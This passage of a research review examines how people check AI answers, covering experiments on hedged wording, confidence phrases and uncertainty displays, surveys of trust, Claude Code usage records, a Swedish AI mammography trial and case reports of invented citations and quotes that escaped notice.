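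Having an answer available may matter more than its tone. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who could always decline to answer. The researchers designed difficult questions so that the AI's advice would be wrong. Access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" responses, whether participants asked for the advice or saw it automatically. Participants with AI access were right about a third as often as those without it, but nearly twice as confident.

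Because the AI was always wrong, these experiments measure how users respond to its errors, not whether the AI helps overall. They also didn't compare a confident tone with an uncertain one. When participants earned money for right answers and lost it for wrong ones, they followed the AI less and declined more questions, though they still declined far fewer than people without AI.

### What hedges do

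*I'm Not Sure, But...* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment on hedged wording, in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers based these answers on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were wrong. One group saw half the answers begin with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and another saw half begin with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". Everyone could search the internet.

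| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Right answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Desire to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Time per question | 2.13 min | 2.10 min | 2.03 min | 1.57 min |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges changed both in the same direction, but not significantly. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't establish that first-person hedges are better for accuracy. The one clear difference between the groups was that first-person hedges made people less keen to use the AI.

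Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one, equivalent to a confidence score with an AUROC of 0.5. The hedges could therefore improve accuracy only by making people rely less on the AI in general. That was bound to help, because the AI was right half the time and people searching by themselves were right 74% of the time. The hedges do seem to have worked as a general warning. In the first-person group, people were right on about 76% of questions with a hedged answer and 74% of those with an unhedged one, compared with 64% in the group that saw no hedges.

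People also rejected some right answers because of the hedges. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues separates the two effects.

| Share of participants' answers that were right | AI's answer not hedged | AI's answer hedged |
|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge, AI right | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| First-person hedge, AI wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal hedge, AI right | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Impersonal hedge, AI wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% |

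A first-person hedge lowered users' accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 when the AI was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate AI, a randomly placed hedge would improve their accuracy only while the AI was right less than about 74% of the time. The limit would be about 57% for the impersonal hedge, which lowered accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 when the AI was wrong.

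Hedges also prompted some checking. In the first-person group, participants drew on their own internet searches for 34% of answers when the AI hedged, compared with 23% when it didn't. Impersonal hedges added about 0.4 minutes to the time participants spent on a question, while first-person hedges added 0.2 minutes, which could be due to chance.

### The same hedge on every answer

A developer worried about overtrust could add "I'm not sure, but" to every answer, or only to the 100 answers that display B marked 59%, of which 41 are wrong. The table compares these options for the chatbot from the earlier examples, which gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, assuming that users react to each hedge as Kim and colleagues' participants did.

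| First-person hedge on | Right answers that users newly reject | Errors that users newly catch |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 answers | 29 | 4 |
| The 100 doubtful answers | 2 | 3 |

With the selective hedge, users would catch most of the errors they would catch if every answer were hedged, and they would reject far fewer right answers. With impersonal hedges on all 1,000 answers, users would reject 111 right answers and catch 8 errors. Hedging every answer could still make sense where errors are very harmful. With the first-person hedge, it would be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did more than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. But like any uniform display of confidence, it would not help users decide which answers to check.

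A uniform hedge would probably have smaller effects, both good and bad, than those in the table. The participants saw hedged answers next to unhedged ones, and this contrast disappears if every answer is hedged. With a 95% accurate AI, 19 of every 20 hedges would be false alarms, so users would have a good reason to stop reacting to them. They may also doubt the motive for hedging. A few of Kim and colleagues' participants thought the AI hedged to avoid liability or protect its credibility, and hedging every answer would make that interpretation more plausible.

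The standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is a uniform hedge placed outside the answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, observe that all the major platforms show such notices and that users often still accept wrong answers uncritically. They also cite work by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced overtrust. Both can be true, because a disclaimer can lower people's overall opinion of a system without helping them find its errors.

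It is plausible that people get used to such notices, since the warnings often turn out to be unnecessary, but this is harder to establish. An experiment would have to follow the same users for weeks and compare how much they check at the start and at the end. Kim and colleagues' participants answered only eight questions, which is too few to confirm or rule out habituation.

### What "very likely" means

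Selective hedging needs words that mean roughly the same to the model and the reader. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to rate 11 probability phrases from 0 to 100 and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did. They gave nearly the same numbers as people for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but tended to rate the other phrases higher. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Few people mean 37, because some take "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%.

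People are also less consistent than models about opposites. Their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to 96. Petridis and colleagues tested whether each model used phrases coherently by having it choose a phrase for a random number and then, in a separate query, give a number for that phrase. Most models gave a number reasonably close to the original, but a few did no better than chance.

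Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the numerical values that people give to 115 phrases expressing confidence, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 answer test questions using such phrases and converted the phrases into numbers. In seven of eight combinations of model and test, these numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The exception was GPT-4o on school maths problems, where the AUROC was below 0.5, meaning that the model tended to word its right answers more doubtfully than its wrong ones.

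The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Petridis and colleagues asked models what the phrases mean, while Duan and colleagues tested which answers the models attach them to. A model can correctly define "very likely" as about 90% and still attach it to answers that are right half the time.

Duan and colleagues therefore developed VOCAL, a method that learns a confidence value for each phrase a particular model uses, choosing the values that best predict which answers are right. If an answer contains a single phrase and there is plenty of data, the best value is the share of answers with that phrase that were right. For rare phrases, VOCAL also uses data from phrases with similar meanings. It clearly did better than other methods that need only one response, and about as well as methods that sample many. A developer could use VOCAL's values to display a number or to choose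 better words. A reader who sees only the original wording still has to rely on what the phrase usually means.

Small disagreements about what a phrase means affect checking time most when the phrase expresses high confidence. In Lijo's checking model, how much longer one reader should check than another depends on the ratio of the error rates they infer from the phrase. A reader who takes "possible" to mean 37% should check for only about 1.3 minutes longer than one who takes it to mean 51%. But a reader who takes "almost certain" to mean 95% should check for 8.9 minutes, while one who takes it to mean 99% should check for 0.8. As AI becomes more accurate, more of its answers belong in this high-confidence range.

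### Marking doubtful words and reasoning steps

A hedge at the start of an answer applies to the whole answer, even when only one of its claims is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether marking the doubtful part works better. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty display, and a quarter saw a bar with one percentage for the whole answer. Another quarter saw a diagram of the reasoning, with a percentage on each argument for or against the conclusion. The last quarter saw individual words shaded red, with darker shades for words the model had given a lower probability.

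| | No display | One score | Marked steps | Marked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Right answers overall | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or the time people took. Marked words made people agree with the AI significantly more often, by about 6 percentage points whether it was right or wrong. The marks had the opposite of their intended effect, increasing acceptance without helping people tell good answers from bad ones. In this test the benefit and the harm cancelled out because the AI was right half the time. With a 95% accurate AI, the same shift would raise overall accuracy by about 5 points, but people would also accept more of the AI's errors,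 so a developer who looked only at accuracy would consider it a success.

Word probabilities may also be a poor guide to which facts are doubtful. Duan and colleagues point out that measures based on them can count a choice between equivalent wordings as uncertainty about the fact. A model that could have written "begins", "starts" or "commences" gives each word a fairly low probability, even if it has little uncertainty about the fact.

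People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps checked outside sources less often. They opened a linked source for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. The diagram didn't make them better at judging answers, which counts against Villavicencio and colleagues' suggestion that it let people judge the answer without outside sources. Some may have treated the diagram as a check that somebody had already done. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool seemed to summarise all the key information.

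A more favourable reading is that people with the diagram still checked selectively, searching the web for 34% of questions when the AI was wrong and 16% when it was right. They checked less with no measurable loss of accuracy, but they also saved no measurable time. With only 48 people per group, the study could easily have missed a small loss of accuracy.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of marking smaller parts. The word marks came from token probabilities, while the model wrote the other scores itself, and the displays looked quite different. Villavicencio and colleagues chose these differences deliberately because real products would need a different method for each display. They also kept answers on which the model was confidently wrong, so the results reflect the effect of current signals rather than the potential effect of accurate marks.

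Explaining an AI's uncertainty may add little to showing it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, some an explanation of its verdict, and some neither. The three groups were almost equally confident in their own decisions (5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale) and reported relying on the AI about equally. People were somewhat more confident when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low.

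### Managing uncertainty in long answers

Marking doubtful passages in a long answer can leave the reader with too many things to check. Mei and colleagues built U-Lens, a tool that lists these passages in order of priority. It explains what might be wrong with each one and suggests what to do, such as searching the web or asking the model a follow-up question.

In the trial, 18 people prepared long AI answers for a teammate and could check only five passages in each. Everyone did the task once with U-Lens and once with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support.

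| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 min | 22.3 min |
| Checks spent on passages without errors | 1.75 of 5 | 0.13 of 5 |
| Checked passages judged correctly | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 3.94 |

U-Lens clearly saved time and effort and directed checks to passages that contained errors, but the difference in correct judgments was not statistically significant. Nearly every passage that people checked with U-Lens was wrong, so their score of 72.5% means that they failed to recognise roughly a quarter of the errors in the passages they checked. Estimates of a confidence display's value usually assume that a check always exposes the error, which was often not true here.

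Thirteen participants said that U-Lens drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were right. But six worried about how it affected their reading of the whole answer, and one admitted to not reading the unmarked text very carefully. Even good marks miss some errors, and readers are less likely to catch these if they skip the unmarked text. The trial may understate this problem, because Mei and colleagues left out answers that were almost free of errors. In a very accurate answer, the marks would include more false alarms, and readers would be less likely to suspect an unmarked error.

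### Linked evidence for the work of agents

An AI agent asked to find the cheapest flat on a property website may return only a name or a price, so the user can't tell from the wording if it searched the wrong city. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 such tasks and found that an agent visited 5.2 web pages on average, of which only 2.2 mattered for checking the answer.

The tool HANSEL picks out the pages with evidence for an AI agent's answer and reopens them with the agent's searches and filters in place. The user can see the evidence highlighted on a live page and correct a wrong filter there. HANSEL is meant to make errors quicker to find, but it doesn't estimate how likely the answer is to be right.

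In a trial, 14 people each checked eight answers from an agent, four of which were wrong. They used HANSEL for four answers and an ordinary chat interface with source links for the other four. Both interfaces also showed a log of the agent's steps.

| | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Right when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
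| Right overall | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Time per correctly completed task | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Effort (1 to 7) | 4.39 | 2.89 |

The savings in time and effort were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not (p = 0.29). The percentages make the accuracy difference look more substantial than it is, because each interface had only 28 cases in which the agent was wrong. Participants got 19 of them right with HANSEL and 17 with the ordinary interface. Researchers would need about 700 such cases per interface to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

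Faster checking is still valuable if it doesn't make people miss more errors. HANSEL cut total time by 22%. If it cut the time to find an error by the same percentage, the share of answers with an escaped error in Lijo's example would fall from 0.85% to 0.66%. This assumes that users keep checking for as long as it is worthwhile. If they only want to finish sooner, they save time but don't catch more errors.

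Linked evidence can also omit pages the user needs. HANSEL found 86% of the pages that human reviewers considered important. Even a complete set shows only the pages the agent used, so it won't reveal that the agent never opened a page listing a cheaper flat. Participants looked beyond the evidence in half of the tasks they completed correctly with HANSEL, compared with 40 of 42 with the ordinary interface. They also knew that their job was to check, and half of the answers were wrong. Someone whose agent has been right for weeks may not open the evidence at all.

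## Surveys, usage records and field trials

Short experiments rarely reproduce the conditions at work and at home, where people choose their own tasks, may use the same AI for months and have to live with the results. But outside the laboratory, researchers seldom know which of the AI's answers were wrong, so they can rarely calculate the share of errors that users catch.

### What people say about checking

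*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 Americans run by Google and the Ad Council Research Institute in May 2025. Of these, 70% thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% found its results very trustworthy. Among the 890 people who gave a usable answer to a question about checking, about 75% said they check its output at least some of the time, and 13% said they always do.

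If most people know that AI makes mistakes, probably few trust everything it says. The survey is less informative about how much people check, because someone who looks up one answer in fifty can truthfully say that they check sometimes. The question may also have prompted a yes by asking people why and how they check. Nor can the survey measure how many errors those checks find.

People gave sensible reasons for checking. Some had seen the AI make mistakes, and others checked when the topic was important or when an error would embarrass them in front of a client. Those who didn't check often said that they used AI only for unimportant things, or that checking would defeat the purpose of using a fast tool. Users in the checking model would behave in roughly the same way. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a March 2026 paper on service workers in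 which the main reason for not validating AI content was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. The model also predicts this if workers face no consequences for the errors they miss.

A few people said they had checked the AI's answers at first but stopped as they came to trust it. This could be complacency or reasonable learning, depending on how many they had checked and how thoroughly. In Lijo's example, it would take about 350 error-free audits to justify stopping.

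Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that such people may skip the check when the only errors are hard to notice. The habit could also cause overtrust to grow as an AI improves. Suppose 50 of an AI's 1,000 answers are wrong, and 30 of those look odd. A user who checks only odd-looking answers finds those 30 and misses the other 20. If the next version avoids 25 of the odd-looking errors, the user finds the remaining 5 and still misses 20.

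| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 5% | 2.5% |
| Error rate judging by the errors the user finds | 3% | 0.5% |
| True rate divided by apparent rate | 1.7 | 5 |

This user reacts correctly to every error they notice but still trusts the better AI far too much. The example assumes that upgrades remove the odd-looking errors first, and the tests of models neither confirm this nor rule it out.

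The survey also asked people to highlight the parts of sample messages that they liked or disliked. People who liked the phrase "AI can make mistakes" outnumbered those who disliked it by 1.5 to 1. For "Verify the results", the ratio was 4 to 1. Kelley and colleagues advise developers to tell users how to check and to avoid repeating vague warnings. That seems reasonable, but they measured which phrases people liked rather than which ones made them check, and an unpopular warning might still work.

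Some respondents wanted to know how often AI is wrong and which kinds of question it answers more reliably, information that a general warning doesn't include.

### Trust has changed less than use

If people trust AI more as it improves, trust should have risen over the past few years. In April 2025 and again in March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked Americans how much of the time they thought they could trust information generated by AI (Quinnipiac University, 2025; Quinnipiac University, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

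| | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Trust AI almost all of the time | 4% | 3% |
| Trust AI most of the time | 18% | 18% |
| Trust AI only some of the time | 51% | 49% |
| Trust AI hardly ever | 24% | 27% |

Far more people used AI for research in 2026, but trust hardly changed. The 2026 poll has a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, so the small differences in trust could be due to chance. Rowe (2025), in *Survey*, reports results from the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The share of respondents who trust the accuracy of AI tools fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, while the share who used the tools or planned to rose from 76% to 84%. Rowe suggests that programmers lose trust as they gain experience, but the new users may have been more sceptical than earlier adopters to begin with.

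People who use AI a lot trust it more. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), based on a poll of 1,090 American adults in November 2025, found that 80% of daily users had some or a lot of trust in information from AI, compared with 20% of people who had never used it. NORC thinks familiarity builds trust. If trust depended only on how often people use AI, the growth in use that NORC measured between April and November 2025 would have raised the share with some or a lot of trust from about 43% to 51%. Quinnipiac found no such rise over a longer period. The comparison is loose because the two polls ask different questions, but it suggests that much of the gap exists because people who already trust AI use it more.

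None of these polls rules out overtrust. The 27% who trust AI "hardly ever" underestimate how often leading chatbots get ordinary facts right, if their answer is taken literally. But someone with a low opinion of AI in general can still accept a particular wrong answer, and no poll covers particular answers.

### What usage records add

Companies that run AI products can see what users do, but only inside the product. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) had a model look for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations between people and its chatbot Claude during one week in January 2026. In about one conversation in eight, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, an app or some code. Users gave more direction in these conversations and were, for example, 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts,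 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

Anthropic suggests that users may treat work as finished when it looks finished. That is plausible, but the index compares conversations with and without artifacts, which differ in more than polish. Someone designing a web page has fewer facts to check than someone asking about a legal deadline. Users may also check work outside the conversation, by running an app or looking up a fact. Kelley and colleagues found that many people compare answers with other sources. A better test of polish would show people the same content in a rough and a finished layout.

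Anthropic's records of Claude Code, its programming agent, come closer to showing how people change with experience. During the period studied, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action unless the user told it to go ahead without asking. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions gave this blanket approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions gave it in more than 40%. Some of the increase may be because people whose agent kept failing had less reason to continue for 750 sessions.

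Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user steps in.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still watching the agent but supervise it differently. Part of the rise is probably due to how users approve actions, though, because those who have given blanket approval have to interrupt to stop a bad action that they could otherwise have refused.

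Longer turns also give users more opportunities to interrupt. If experienced users' turns contain 1.8 times as many actions, their interruptions per action haven't increased. A difference of that size is quite possible. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, used a model to rate each user's expertise at the task. An expert's instruction typically set off 12 actions and a novice's about 5. This is only a rough guide, because expertise at a task differs from experience with the tool.

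Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. The high approval rate may mean that people click without reading, but users would also be right to approve that often if nearly all the actions were harmless.

### When less checking is justified

Usage records that show less checking can't establish overtrust, because a well-informed user also checks a better system less. In Lijo's example, a user whose AI improves from a 10% error rate to 2% should spend eight minutes less checking each output. Another user, whose AI still has a 10% error rate, might make the same cut because they wrongly believe it has improved. This second user loses about 12 minutes per output on average, but the two users' records would look the same. Researchers can tell them apart only if they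 also know each AI's error rate and how much harm its errors do.

Anthropic reported that its staff intervened less in Claude Code's work as it improved. Between August and December 2025, the tool's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People also have less reason to check actions they can easily undo, and in Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, a model classified only 0.8% as irreversible.

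The study of expertise also found that less step-by-step control went with better results. Claude did more work per instruction for skilled users, and 28–33% of sessions with users of at least intermediate skill ended in a verified success, compared with 15% of sessions with novices. A success counted as verified if there was evidence such as passing tests, saved work or the user's confirmation. The link between expertise and verified success may partly result from how expertise was rated. The model based its ratings partly on what users asked Claude to verify, and users who ask for tests are also more likely to end up with a success that tests can verify.

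Less reassuringly, people had some involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but in only 67% on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Claude performs worst on complex tasks, so people should check those more if errors were equally easy to find in every task. Anthropic explains that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. People may check the finished result instead, which these records would miss. If they don't, they are checking where it is convenient rather than where the risk is greatest.

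A successful session can also leave a hidden flaw in the code. Usage records can't include errors that nobody noticed, which matter most for overtrust.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening is one of the few uses of AI in which researchers eventually learn about many of the errors that nobody noticed at the time, because many missed cancers later cause symptoms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan. For the other half, AI software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The software also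 helped the radiologists detect cancers.

The score worked as a confidence signal, which the screening programme used to decide which scans to read twice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that the AI reduced the reading workload by 44.3% in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. If workload means the number of readings, that is about 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, so roughly one scan in nine went to a second radiologist.

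An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by the total number of screen-detected and interval cancers.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
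| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found a significantly larger share of cancers without raising more false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12% is therefore too strong. The trial met its main aim of showing that AI did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%.

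Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening rather than from fewer interval cancers. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.21 fewer per 1,000 appeared later as interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have surfaced before the next round. Finding them early may save lives, but some may never have caused harm, which would make them cases of overdiagnosis. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

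The trial shows that people can safely do much less checking if a good signal determines where they check. Two features of the trial limit how far this applies to chatbots. A fixed rule assigned the second readings, so nobody had to notice a score and decide how to respond. And at least one radiologist still read each scan, including those with the lowest scores.

Gommers and colleagues' main results don't include how often radiologists overlooked a cancer the software had rated as low risk, which would be the closest measure of overreliance. Smaller studies suggest that radiologists do overlook such cancers. Sánchez describes one in which ten British readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A screening programme can still find more cancers overall, as the Swedish one did,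 if the AI helps readers find enough of the others.

Results also depend on how common cancer is among the scans. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 scans, half of which showed cancer. They found 81% of the cancers without AI and 75% with it, while their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The developers had set the AI to perform like radiologists in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so it may have made the readers more reluctant to report cancer. A lower threshold might have suited this set better. Radiologists had found only 61% of the same cancers in the original screening, which resembles the prevalence effect in Evans and colleagues' study.

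### Less favourable evidence from hospitals

The strongest evidence in Sánchez's review that clinicians follow wrong advice comes from test sets and written cases, not from routine care. In one experiment, even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI suggested the wrong category, compared with 82.3% when it suggested the right one. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use.

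A study of routine care at four Polish centres followed 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies, sometimes with an AI that pointed out possible growths in the bowel. In the three months before the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. They may have come to depend on the AI's prompts and looked less carefully without them. But the study had no control group, and the patients may have differed between the two periods.

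This study measured what happened when the AI was switched off and did not test whether doctors catch the AI's errors. Its results do suggest that a helpful system can cause harm later. If people lose skill or stop searching for themselves, they will also be worse at finding the system's later errors.

The other study examined the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns hospital staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, its AUROC was 0.63. It detected only a third of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

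Here, it was mainly the hospitals that overtrusted the software, not the clinicians. A nurse who sees one alert at a time can notice that many are false but can't easily tell how many cases the software misses, because a missed case produces no alert. Counting the missed cases requires comparing the software's output with what happened to all the patients. The case shows that an organisation can overtrust a poor system for years if nobody measures its errors. It doesn't support the claim that accuracy itself causes overtrust, since the software was not accurate.

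### AI-drafted clinical notes

Doctors increasingly use AI to draft patient notes. Axios reports on a study at Yale School of Medicine in which first-year medical students revised their own clinical notes using AI-generated drafts. The students generally maintained the quality of their notes, although the drafts often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. Two-thirds of the students found the drafts helpful as a starting point, and 21% thought the tool might make it harder to learn to write a good note.

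An omission is hard to notice in a fluent draft because nothing on the page is wrong. In Matzen and colleagues' experiment, people were likewise worse at catching targets the AI had missed than at catching its false alarms. The Yale students had an advantage because they could compare the draft with their own notes. A doctor who starts from the AI's draft can rely only on memory, and may have seen several other patients by then. The Yale study therefore supports using AI to improve a note that somebody has already written, but doesn't show that doctors would catch the same omissions without an existing note.

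### Case reports of escaped errors

Case reports show that AI errors can get past professionals. Ibrahim and colleagues mention a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six cases that a language model had invented. Axios gives two more recent examples. A journalist who covered AI lost his job in 2026 after his story about a rogue AI agent included quotes that an AI had made up. The New York Times later found several invented or misattributed quotes in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality.

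Finding these errors took no special skill. A lawyer can look up a cited case, and a journalist can search for a quote or ask the person who supposedly said it. The people involved had a lot to lose, and the journalist at least knew that AI makes things up, but this was evidently not enough to make them check every quote or citation. One plausible reason is that an invented quote looks like a real one, so a person who checks only what looks suspicious will miss it.

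Researchers can't use such cases alone to calculate the share of an AI's errors that users miss. They would also have to count the errors that users caught, and a lawyer who deletes an invented case before filing has no reason to report it. The count would also have to include missed errors that nobody ever discovered. Calculating even the share of documents with a known error requires the total number of documents. Ten published cases could come from 1,000 briefs written with AI, a rate of 1%, or from a million, a rate of 0.001%.

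The cases that become public are also unusual. A journalist fooled by AI while writing about AI is more newsworthy than an accountant with a wrong figure in a spreadsheet. Errors that are easy to prove, such as citing a court case that doesn't exist, are more likely to come to light than a misleading summary of a real case. Case reports may therefore make invented sources look like the main danger, even if subtler errors go unnoticed more often.

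Larger collections of cases have the same limits. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models classify 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and failures involving AI. They counted a report as overreliance only if all three models agreed that people had relied on an AI without adequate checking. The number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025, while their share of all incidents stayed substantial. The rise doesn't show that people checked less carefully, because they also used AI far more. The share doesn't show this either, because it would stay the same if every kind of incident became half as common per use.
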